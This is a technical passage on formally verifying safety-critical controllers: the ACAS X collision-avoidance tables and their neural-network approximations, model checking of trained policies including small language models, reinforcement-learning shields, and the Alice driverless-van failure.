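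In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's version, each state records the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the last advisory, whether the pilot is following it, and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, up to 40 seconds. A pilot who has not yet responded to an ordinary advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. The other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random.

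Dynamic programming finds the cheapest policy by working backwards from the moment the aircraft meet. With *t* seconds left, the score of action *a* in state *s* is

score_t(*s*, *a*) = cost(*s*, *a*) + average over next states *s*′ of [lowest score_{t−1}(*s*′, *a*′) over all *a*′]

The average weights each next state by its probability. With no time left, the score is a fixed penalty if the state is a near collision, and zero otherwise.

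A model with three states is small enough to work through by hand. The other aircraft is above, level or below, and the two aircraft will meet after two steps. If they are level when they meet, the near collision carries a penalty of 100. Once they are at different altitudes, they stay at different altitudes. At each step while they are level, issuing no advisory carries no penalty and leaves them level with probability 1/2. Issuing an advisory carries a penalty of 8 and reduces that probability to 1/10.

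| Steps left, aircraft level | Score of silence | Score of an advisory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 × 100 = 50 | 8 + 1/10 × 100 = 18 | Advisory |
| 2 | 1/2 × 18 = 9 | 8 + 1/10 × 18 = 9.8 | Silence |

The second row uses 18, the better score from the first row, because the system will choose again one step later. The best policy is to wait, then issue an advisory if the aircraft are still at the same height. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found the same behavior in the real table. When two aircraft start at the same height, the controller issues no advisory for a long time, since random movement will probably separate them and the system can then send its own aircraft the other way.

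### Probabilistic model checking

The cheapest policy may still be too dangerous. Requirements about risk need a logic with probabilities, such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. PCTL replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on at least one path" with a bound on probability. The formula

P<0.02 [F near collision]

means that the probability of ever reaching a near collision is below 2 per cent. Writing P=? instead asks the checker for the probability itself.

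A fixed policy has only one action in each state, so the checker can work backwards as before, using probabilities instead of costs. In the example, the probability of a near collision is 1/10 with one step left and 1/2 × 1/10 = 5 per cent with two steps left. The lowest-cost policy therefore fails the 2 per cent requirement. Issuing an advisory at both steps would reduce the risk to 1 per cent, and raising the cost of a near collision from 100 to 200 would make that policy optimal.

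The result also depends on the pilot. If the aircraft stays level after an advisory with probability 4/10 instead of 1/10, the risk under the original policy rises from 5 to 20 per cent. If the other aircraft may do anything, its moves have no probabilities, so the checker can only report that a near collision is possible.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied PCTL to an early version of ACAS X, which they rebuilt from a 2011 report because they did not have access to the current version. Their model had 4,815,720 states. PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, could load a simplified version of the model but not analyse it, so they wrote their own program. It saved memory by keeping only the results for the previous second, since each step of the calculation uses no others.

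From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,400. When the pilot always reacted at once, the highest probability was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in this model therefore came from slow or unresponsive pilots. In one of the remaining near collisions, the other aircraft climbed faster, then slowed its climb just as the pilot began to follow an advisory to descend.

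PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas. One such nested property concerned states in which the system is certain to give no advice even though the probability of a near collision exceeds 10 per cent. These states occur when both aircraft are flying level, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of meeting. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute this to the costs, probably because an advisory is penalised even when it comes too late to help. The probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3 per cent from any starting state.

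The original table's grid has only 21 values each for height and speed. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the table on finer grids with the same costs, near collisions became more likely, because the optimiser used the extra precision to issue fewer advisories and so lower the total cost. They then searched for new costs that would meet a set of targets, and found controllers that matched or beat the original on every criterion while reducing the probability of a near collision by about 17 per cent.

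The grid's resolution also affects the computed risk. Averaged over starting states on a collision course, the original controller's risk was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a moderately fine grid and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on the finest. Simulating nearly 39 million encounters without a grid gave an estimate between 2.48 and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴. The coarser grid overestimated the risk here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in every case.

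All these figures rely on the same assumptions about pilots and aircraft used to produce the table. If real pilots respond less often than assumed, the optimiser and the checker are wrong in the same way.

### Regions in which an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used a separate model, without probabilities or a grid, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They modeled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with continuous motion given by differential equations. Such a system has infinitely many states, so they proved its safety with a theorem prover, KeYmaera, instead of searching its states.

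The verification assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot follows an advisory with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity (*g*/4). Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The least the pilot may do is accelerate at *g*/4 for about 3 seconds and then climb steadily. After 10 seconds the aircraft is at least 25 × 10 − 39 = 211 feet higher, where 39 feet is the height it failed to gain while building up to the full climb rate. Every other permitted response takes it higher. If the other aircraft is flying level at the original height and comes within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds, the two are more than 100 feet apart vertically.

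A pilot who flies level for the first 5 seconds gains only 25 × 5 − 39 = 86 feet in that time, which is a near collision. The proved version allows for a worse case, in which the pilot accelerates the wrong way during the delay.

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas in the speeds, accelerations and delay that describe the whole region of positions of the other aircraft for which the advisory is safe. They used KeYmaera to check the proof that no near collision can occur at any later time if each advisory is issued only when the other aircraft is in that advisory's region. These regions work like the inductive invariants used to verify hardware.

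The verification needed two descriptions of each region, one that made the proof manageable and one that a computer could evaluate quickly for billions of situations. For the simplest model, transferring the safety proof from one description to the other originally took more than 200 proof commands. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, reduced this to 16 with a method for replacing part of a model without redoing the whole proof.

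### Comparing the regions with the table

Jeannin and colleagues then compared these regions with the table in run 13, the current version of ACAS X for crewed aircraft at the time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) reports 29,212,664 interpolation regions in the core table. These are the cells between grid points, where the system blends neighbouring scores. Including the horizontal geometry, the grid has 648,591,384,375 points.

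For a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the 2015 comparison classed 97.7 per cent of the points as "safe or unresolvable" and 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion, as counterexamples. A counterexample is a point where the table's advisory is outside its safe region but another advisory would be inside its own. An unresolvable point is one where no advisory is provably safe, for instance because the aircraft are already too close. The 97.7 per cent includes unresolvable points, so it is not the share of points with safe advice.

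The 2016 paper reports a check of about 196 billion points. For a pilot who reacts at once, 15.4 billion are counterexamples and 10.4 billion are unresolvable. The table's advice is provably safe under these assumptions at the remaining points, about 87 per cent of the total.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, they pass through the same height after about 10 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and are 560 feet apart vertically when they meet. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off about 68 feet above its starting height. The other aircraft descends 500 feet in the 20 seconds and ends up only 32 feet above it, so following the advice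 causes the near collision.

In a very similar case, Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The designers had also found this kind of behaviour in simulations and were correcting it.

The designers objected to many of the other counterexamples because the proof required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it so. This reduced the number of counterexamples from billions to millions. The table shows how the counts depend on the pilot's behavior. A "steady" pilot holds the vertical speed until responding and then accelerates exactly as assumed, while an "erratic" pilot may accelerate up or down by as much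 as *g*/2 before responding and may respond too strongly.

| Seconds before pilot follows first advisory, then second | Counterexamples, steady pilot | Counterexamples, erratic pilot | Unresolvable, steady pilot | Unresolvable, erratic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 266 million | 399 million | 11.0 billion | 11.0 billion |
| 1, 2 | 100 million | 164 million | 11.3 billion | 11.7 billion |
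| 3, 5 | 39 million | 669 million | 11.5 billion | 12.9 billion |
| 5, 7 | 32 million | 899 million | 11.6 billion | 14.2 billion |

For a steady pilot, longer delays reduce the number of counterexamples, because a counterexample requires a better advisory to exist, and one exists in fewer situations when the pilot responds slowly. The number of unresolvable points rises with the delay for both kinds of pilot, so the drop in counterexamples does not indicate an improvement.

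Not every counterexample is dangerous, since the regions leave out some safe situations. But Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covered only the grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X blends the scores and can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground.

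### An aircraft that does not fly straight

The assumption that the other aircraft keeps a constant course excludes the case where its pilot also tries to avoid a collision but turns the wrong way. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this assumption and models the encounter as a game, like the one between a synthesised controller and its environment. The other aircraft may manoeuvre freely within fixed limits, and the proof must give a winning strategy for the pilot who receives the advisory.

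In the model with vertical manoeuvres, the other aircraft can accelerate up or down by at most *c*. ACAS X tracks its position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot must choose an acceleration without knowing what the other aircraft will do. The other aircraft may change its acceleration any number of times before the pilot chooses again.

The winning strategy is to accelerate at *g*/4 + *c* in the advised direction. Even if the other aircraft accelerates the same way at its maximum, *c*, their accelerations still differ by at least *g*/4. Once the aircraft are separating at the advised rate, the pilot continues to accelerate at *c* so that the other cannot catch up. The safe region for an aircraft flying straight can stay the same because only the relative motion matters. If *c* is *g*/8, the pilot needs 3*g*/8, which is 1.5 times the *g*/4 that the earlier proof required.

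The two guarantees also differ in what the pilot must do. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every response that obeys the advisory is safe, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved that a safe response exists. The second guarantee may therefore not cover a pilot who obeys by accelerating at only *g*/4. Cleaveland and colleagues also point out that no strategy can work against every aircraft more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own, which is why *c* needs a limit. In another of their models, the other aircraft can change how fast it approaches horizontally.

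### Neural networks in place of the table

The ACAS X tables are too large for some certified aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate them. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this for VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS X. They replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table with nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, that took up 103 kilobytes in total. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time.

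That percentage does not show whether the remaining 5.1 per cent matter. Checking that a network gives sensible advice in single situations is not enough either, because each piece of advice changes the next situation. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore checked the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the aircraft they steer:

1. Divide the possible heights, vertical speeds and times into 653,600 cells.
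2. For each cell, use a network-verification program to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Start with all cells 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.
4. Add every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories, and repeat.
5. Stop when a near collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells no longer changes.

Like the grouped states in abstraction refinement, the set may include states the system can't reach, but it includes every state the system can reach. If it contains no near collision, the system is therefore safe under the assumed motion. Because this method considers every possible behavior, however unlikely, Julian and Kochenderfer had to restrict the pilot's behavior more than the MDP did. They also assumed that the other aircraft flies level.

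When the pilot responded immediately with exactly the average acceleration, the aircraft always passed at least 390 feet apart vertically. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the acceleration vary by up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, and the smallest separation fell to 101 feet, just enough for the proof to hold. At 6 feet per second squared, it fell to 12 feet and the proof failed, though this does not show that the real system would fail.

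A pilot delay of 3 seconds made near collisions reachable even without such variation. The network would advise a descent while the pilot was still following an older instruction to climb. Once the aircraft had passed above the other one, the network would reverse its advice, and this could happen repeatedly. Blocking a second reversal made it possible again to prove that near collisions were unreachable.

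In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked networks of this type against the regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. Genin and colleagues had earlier verified a simplified version of the controller's outputs, but Teuber and colleagues analysed the networks themselves. If a network always respects the regions, their safety guarantee applies to it for unlimited time, so the program can check the network's advice without simulating the flight.

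With the other aircraft in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six of the eight networks tested were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb, the network switched to a strong descent, and a near collision followed 6 seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, even the two networks that were safe for level flight had counterexamples.

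Julian and Kochenderfer's positive result is consistent with this. They followed encounters from 40 seconds out, so advice for situations that never arise could not affect the outcome. Teuber and colleagues examined every situation in the proved region from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, including any that the networks' own advice could not lead to. Their test matters more if a sensor error or an unexpected manoeuvre puts the aircraft somewhere the closed-loop model excludes.

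### Deployment

In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected airliners to start using ACAS X around 2020. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, has since become an international standard, according to Julian and Kochenderfer, but that does not by itself mean that many airliners carry it in 2026. NASA's uncrewed aircraft Ikhana has flown demonstrations of ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

The checks described here covered an early design, run 13 and an open-source imitation, so their numbers do not apply to the standardised table. Engineers would have to recompute the probabilities for each new MDP. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse the proof, but they still have to compare each new table with the regions.

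## Learned policies, checked after training or shielded at run time

The program that computed the ACAS X table was given every probability in its model, but reinforcement learning produces policies without being given such probabilities. A learning program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. The result is often a neural network that takes the current state and returns an action. A high average reward doesn't show that the network avoids rare disasters, and nobody can work out the policy by reading the network's weights.

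A model checker can still examine such a policy without analyzing the network's internals, but someone must first describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), the kind of model used for ACAS X.

### Querying a trained policy state by state

The tool COOL-MC runs the network in every state that the policy can reach and records the answers. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, describes the procedure:

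1. Start in the initial state and query the network for its action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Query the network in each new state, and continue until no new states appear.
4. Pass the result to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability of the event in question.

If a state offers 31 actions, the tool follows only the one the policy picks and skips any states reachable only through the other 30. With one action left in each state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which the transitions are random but there are no choices left to make. The network's size affects only how long each query takes.

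Gross applied the tool to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The model uses demand data from a regional bank in the Netherlands. Each state records the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups, the order due the next morning, and whether the next step is a policy decision or a random event. On weekdays the policy can order up to 30 units, as long as they fit in storage, and each unit represents four pools of platelets. The penalty for a unit of unmet demand is five times that for an expired unit.

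The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy can reach only 5,209 of them. Storm computed a 2.9 per cent probability that the bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day). The probability that storage fills up, which Gross treats as a sign of potential waste, was 1.1 per cent.

Gross also used temporal logic to calculate a more specific probability, that stock stays at 5 units or more until it runs out. This was 1.5 per cent, so in about half of all stockouts a single day's demand empties the store without any earlier low-stock warning. In the other half, stock had fallen below 5 units at some point, though not necessarily just before the stockout. Gross then replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6 and repeated the check. This probability and the overall probability of a stockout hardly changed, which suggests that the policy places these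 orders when stock is already ample.

This MDP was small enough for Storm to solve in full, and the lowest stockout probability that any policy can achieve is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The trained policy's 2.9 per cent is roughly 90 million times higher, though one would expect some gap because it was minimising a combined cost rather than this probability. Querying a policy state by state makes most sense for larger models, where nobody can compute the best policy but a trained one may still visit only a manageable number of states. The 2.9 per cent applies only to the assumed demand, so another hospital would need a new check.

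### A language model as the policy

The same procedure works for anything that returns an action when given a state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to language models. One program turns the state into a written prompt, which might give a taxi's coordinates, its remaining fuel and the task. A second program extracts an action from the model's answer, or returns a default or an error if it finds none.

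They tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer, in three environments:

- A taxi must reach a filling station before it runs out of fuel.
- An agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 cells with holes in the ice. It moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.
- A trader buys and sells shares and must avoid losing everything.

The table gives the probability of the bad outcome in each environment. The last row shows policies trained by reinforcement learning.

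| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's zero on the lake, which looks like the best result in that column, comes from a policy that reaches only 4 states, with 10 transitions between them. These counts fit an agent that answers "up" in every cell of the top row, where the edge of the grid blocks the move and the agent only slides from side to side. Such an agent can never reach the goal in the opposite corner, at least six moves away, so it meets the safety property without completing its task, like the robot that kept the door shut.

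The Markov chains were tiny, with at most 17 states on the lake and 691 in the stock market, and nearly all the time was spent waiting for the language models to answer. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of these models, took more than four hours on the lake's 17 states because it reasons at length before it answers. Much larger models now exist, so the probabilities in the table are little guide to what language models can do today. The experiment mainly shows that the method works, and under what conditions.

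The verdict holds only if the same prompt always gets the same answer, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed. A model that draws its answers at random follows a different policy, so the verdict does not apply to it. In principle the tool could add the probability of each answer to the Markov chain, as researchers already do for randomised policies from reinforcement learning, but the software that ran the language models did not provide these probabilities.

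The policy must also be memoryless, so the prompt may contain only the current state. An agent that takes its earlier steps into account needs a model whose states record those steps, which can cause state-space explosion. The verdict covers only one combination of prompt wording, language model and the program that reads its answers, so anyone who rephrases the prompt must repeat the check.

### How a shield works

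Checking requires a finished policy, but the policy keeps changing during training. The learner also tries actions partly to find out what they do, which is dangerous outside a simulator. A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs.

Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues proposed using reactive synthesis to build such components in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their shields monitor a system's outputs and correct a wrong one immediately, changing as little as possible. A "*k*-stabilizing" shield is also guaranteed to return control within *k* steps. Some specifications have no such shield for any *k*. In the paper's example, the shield must replace a forbidden first output with one of two alternatives, neither of which guarantees recovery. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes the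 same problem in drone mission planning. Its "admissible" shields are designed without the assumption that the system works against them. When such a shield cannot guarantee recovery within *k* steps, it tries to recover as soon as the system's behaviour permits.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to policies that are still learning. Their construction needs a safety property and an abstract model of the environment. It treats the two as a game of the kind used in reactive synthesis and computes the winning region, which contains every state from which the system can still stay safe whatever the environment does:

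1. Start with all states that do not violate the property.
2. Remove each state in which every action might lead out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside the region.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never fill up or run dry. The learner must save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

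The game has 602 states. Suppose the valve is closed and the tank contains 94 litres. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres and fill the tank if nobody draws water, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank in three seconds, so the shield forbids closing it below 4. At all other levels the learner is free to experiment. A rule triggered only by a full tank would apply too late, because the valve may have to stay open for two more seconds.

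A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of safe actions to pick from, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with such a list. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It also works with a finished policy that cannot be retrained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, the designer must decide whether to penalise a rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Without a penalty, the learner may never stop proposing unsafe actions, and even a penalty does not guarantee that it stops, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

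### Shields that permit some risk

If every action carries some risk, a shield that permits only actions certain to be safe will block them all. Probabilistic shields permit an action when its risk is low enough. An action's risk is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible. A model checker computes this risk in advance for every action in every state.

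Suppose a state offers three actions with risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute limit. If no action meets the limit, their pre-shield falls back on the least risky one. Other shields use a relative limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give the rule as

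δ × (risk of the action) ≤ lowest risk of any action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

| Rule | Risk 0.01 | Risk 0.02 | Risk 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of 0.05 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Absolute limit of 0.001 | allowed as the least risky | blocked | blocked |
| Relative limit, δ = 0.5 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
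| Relative limit, δ = 1 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with absolute limits of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. With either limit, the agent rarely fell in and soon earned high rewards. Without a shield, it also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent can take an optional 10 per cent risk at each of two successive decisions, and then faces another 10 per cent risk that it cannot avoid. The total risk is 10 per cent if it takes neither optional risk, 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent if it takes one, and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent if it takes both. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows the optional risk at each decision, because taking it raises the risk from 10 to 19 per cent, which is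 less than double. A limit of 20 per cent on the whole run would allow only one. Absolute limits have the same weakness, since an agent that takes a separate 2 per cent risk at each of 50 steps has about a 64 per cent chance of an accident.

A shield that records the agent's earlier risks would handle these examples, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory cannot solve the problem in general. For example, a coin toss might lead to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, with a limit of 50 per cent on the risk of death over the whole run. A policy that takes the fatal action only after heads meets this limit, and so does one that takes it only after tails. The shield can observe which room the agent is in, but not what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that always takes it is certain to die, but if it blocks the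 action in either room, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. So no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. When the permitted risk is zero, the ordinary shield does both.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have behaved perfectly in situations that did not arise. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it lets some unacceptable ones through. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst and is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no unnecessary risk. A third kind fixes in advance where the agent may take risks, for example by allowing the fatal action only after heads. It can learn from logs which actions the agent tries to take, and allow each one as long as the total risk stays within the limit.

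These additions have to wait until a run is over. In the coin example, allowing the fatal action in any one room alone is acceptable. A shield that updated itself during a run would therefore allow it in whichever room the agent had entered, and the agent would die every time.

### Shields that block progress

An agent can stay safe and still reach a state from which it can no longer finish its task. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) address this in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* by computing the shield from a GR(1) specification, which can include recurring goals as well as safety rules. The winning region then contains only states from which the controller can still achieve the goals, provided the environment assumptions hold. As with the audited robot supervisors, the agent may still never pursue those goals.

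They also address environment assumptions that turn out to be false. In their first experiment, a mine pump has to run after the water rises too high and stay off after methane appears, to avoid an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no action left to allow. The program then pauses the agent, drops the assumption, and searches for the smallest change that makes the specification realizable again. Here, the change is to require pumping only when there is no methane.

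Georgescu and colleagues also required the controller to clear high water eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane can stay forever, so they had to assume that methane-free periods of two steps keep recurring. The realizability check showed that they needed this assumption, which a hand-written controller might have relied on without anyone noticing.

They trained each agent where the original assumption held and then tested it where the assumption failed. Rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

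| Controller | Average reward in the test | Runs that met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned policy, fixed shield with both rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learned policy, shield repaired during the run | −765 | 100% |

Two methods that discourage violations during training, instead of blocking them, met the requirements in every training run but in only about 1 per cent of test runs. The repaired shield overrode the agent in 19 per cent of steps.

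The requirements in the last column are the repaired ones, which accept high water for as long as methane is present. A program generated this repair. Preferring high water to an explosion seems sensible, but an engineer can still inspect and reject the change, because the method expresses it as a readable formula.

The second experiment used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine picks up divers and must not run out of oxygen. The original specification included the assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The shield computed from this specification failed in every test run. The shield repaired during play prevented every oxygen failure and scored 59 points on average, while one computed in advance from the repaired specification scored 76. The two methods without shields also kept the submarine safe,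 but scored only 20 and 22 because their learned policies were extremely cautious. The repair kept the oxygen guarantee by dropping the requirement to reach divers at depths the submarine could no longer visit safely.

Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the search for a repair could become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. The delay matters more in a real mine, where water keeps rising during the search, than in a video game that can be paused.

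### Probabilities known only from samples

The probabilistic shields above take the probabilities as given, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Suppose an engineer tries an action 100 times and never sees an accident. The estimated risk is zero, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 3.6 per cent. After 10,000 trials without an accident, the upper end is about 0.04 per cent.

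Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield from such intervals instead of single estimates. They assume an opponent picks the unknown probabilities from within the intervals, and the shield must keep the risk within the limit even for the worst choice. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, the safety guarantee holds with at least that confidence.

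Their shield also limits the risk of the whole run. It gives the agent a budget, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the shield checks that the average of these budgets does not exceed the current one, even under the worst-case probabilities. In the coin example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, which averages 0.5. It may then take the fatal action after heads but not after tails. The proof by Heck and colleagues concerns shields that receive no such declaration in advance, so the two results are consistent.

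Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in three environments, each in two versions, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. In one environment, an agent fills a streaming media buffer at a fast or slow rate, and with a probability of at least one half it must use the fast rate no more than 50 times in 100 steps. Shields that relied on single estimates often missed the required probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it every time. With few samples they were overcautious and earned less reward, but their results approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the samples increased. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measured safety rate comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so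 the rates are rough and the proof is stronger evidence.

For their proof, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the possible events are known or that every possible event has at least a certain known probability. They need this assumption because no number of samples can rule out an event that has never occurred. The samples also came from a simulator, so the confidence level doesn't measure how well the simulator matches reality.

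### Imperfect sensors and incomplete models

A shield also depends on measurements of the system's state. If the gauge on the water tank can be wrong by 5 litres, a reading of 89 may mean 94, so the shield must forbid opening the valve at readings above 88 instead of above 93. More generally, it must allow only actions that are safe in every state compatible with the sensor readings so far. The shield blocks more actions when the sensors reveal less, and there may be no action that is safe in all these states. Pranger and Könighofer mention 2023 work by Carr and colleagues that extends shields to partially observable environments.

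Someone also has to supply the model. Pranger and Könighofer say that few reinforcement learning researchers have the expertise this requires, and that this is one reason those researchers seldom use shields. Their software generates the model from the definition of a grid game, so the two match by construction. Physical environments have no such definition. The software also lists states one by one, which restricts it to small models.

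A shield needs a much simpler model than a complete controller would. The water tank model leaves out the heater, although the learner is trying to reduce the heater's energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that the model include every behavior of the real environment that matters for safety. It may include more, in which case the shield blocks some actions needlessly.

The guarantee fails if the model omits behaviour that can occur. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the shield is not designed to keep the system safe afterwards. If the pipe to the tank can deliver 3 litres per second instead of the modelled 2, the shield still lets the learner open the valve at 93 litres. Three seconds of flow can then add 9 litres, and the tank overflows.

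## Checking self-driving planners on roads that no model fully describes

In 2007 a driverless van called Alice got stuck in a busy intersection, repeatedly starting and braking, and nearly caused a collision. Caltech had entered it in the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One qualifying test required left turns into a stream of 10 to 12 cars with human drivers. Alice behaved dangerously in both attempts and was out of the competition.

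A team of 50 had spent 15 months on the van. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) report that the defect had not appeared in more than 300 miles of autonomous test driving or in extensive simulation. The team had tested each component separately, under "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others.

### How Alice got stuck

Three parts of the system were involved. The path planner produced a series of points for the van to follow. A separate obstacle-avoidance program braked hard if the van came too close to something or strayed too far from its path. The interface to the steering hardware limited steering at low speeds, to protect the mechanism. Together they produced a loop:

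1. Alice moves off slowly, and the planner asks for a sharp left turn.
2. At that speed the steering cannot follow the turn, so Alice strays from the path.
3. The obstacle-avoidance program brakes.
4. The planner computes a new path from Alice's present position. The turn is now even sharper, and the loop returns to the second step.

In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues worked out when the van would stay close to its path. In their model, the largest possible steering angle is proportional to speed. One of their illustrations uses 0.1 radians for each metre per second and a wheelbase of 3.5 metres. With those values, the van's tightest turn has a radius of about 6.4 metres at 5 metres per second, but about 17 metres at 2 metres per second.

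The proof uses an inductive invariant, adapted to continuous motion as in the ACAS X proofs. The invariant limits the van's distance from the path, the steering angle needed to correct its course, and its speed. Speed has a lower limit as well as an upper one because a slow van cannot steer enough. The van must travel at 3 metres per second or more if corrections can require 0.3 radians, and at 5 metres per second or more if they can require 0.5 radians.

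Wongpiromsarn and colleagues derived two main conditions for the other parts of the system:

- The planner may ask for a sharp turn only after a long enough segment, since the van corrects its position and direction as it drives along.
- The brakes may come on only above the minimum speed, with a small margin, and must come off before the van slows to it.

A designer who wants sharper turns must therefore accept a higher minimum speed for braking. Alice's designers had not quantified this trade-off, and they allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed.

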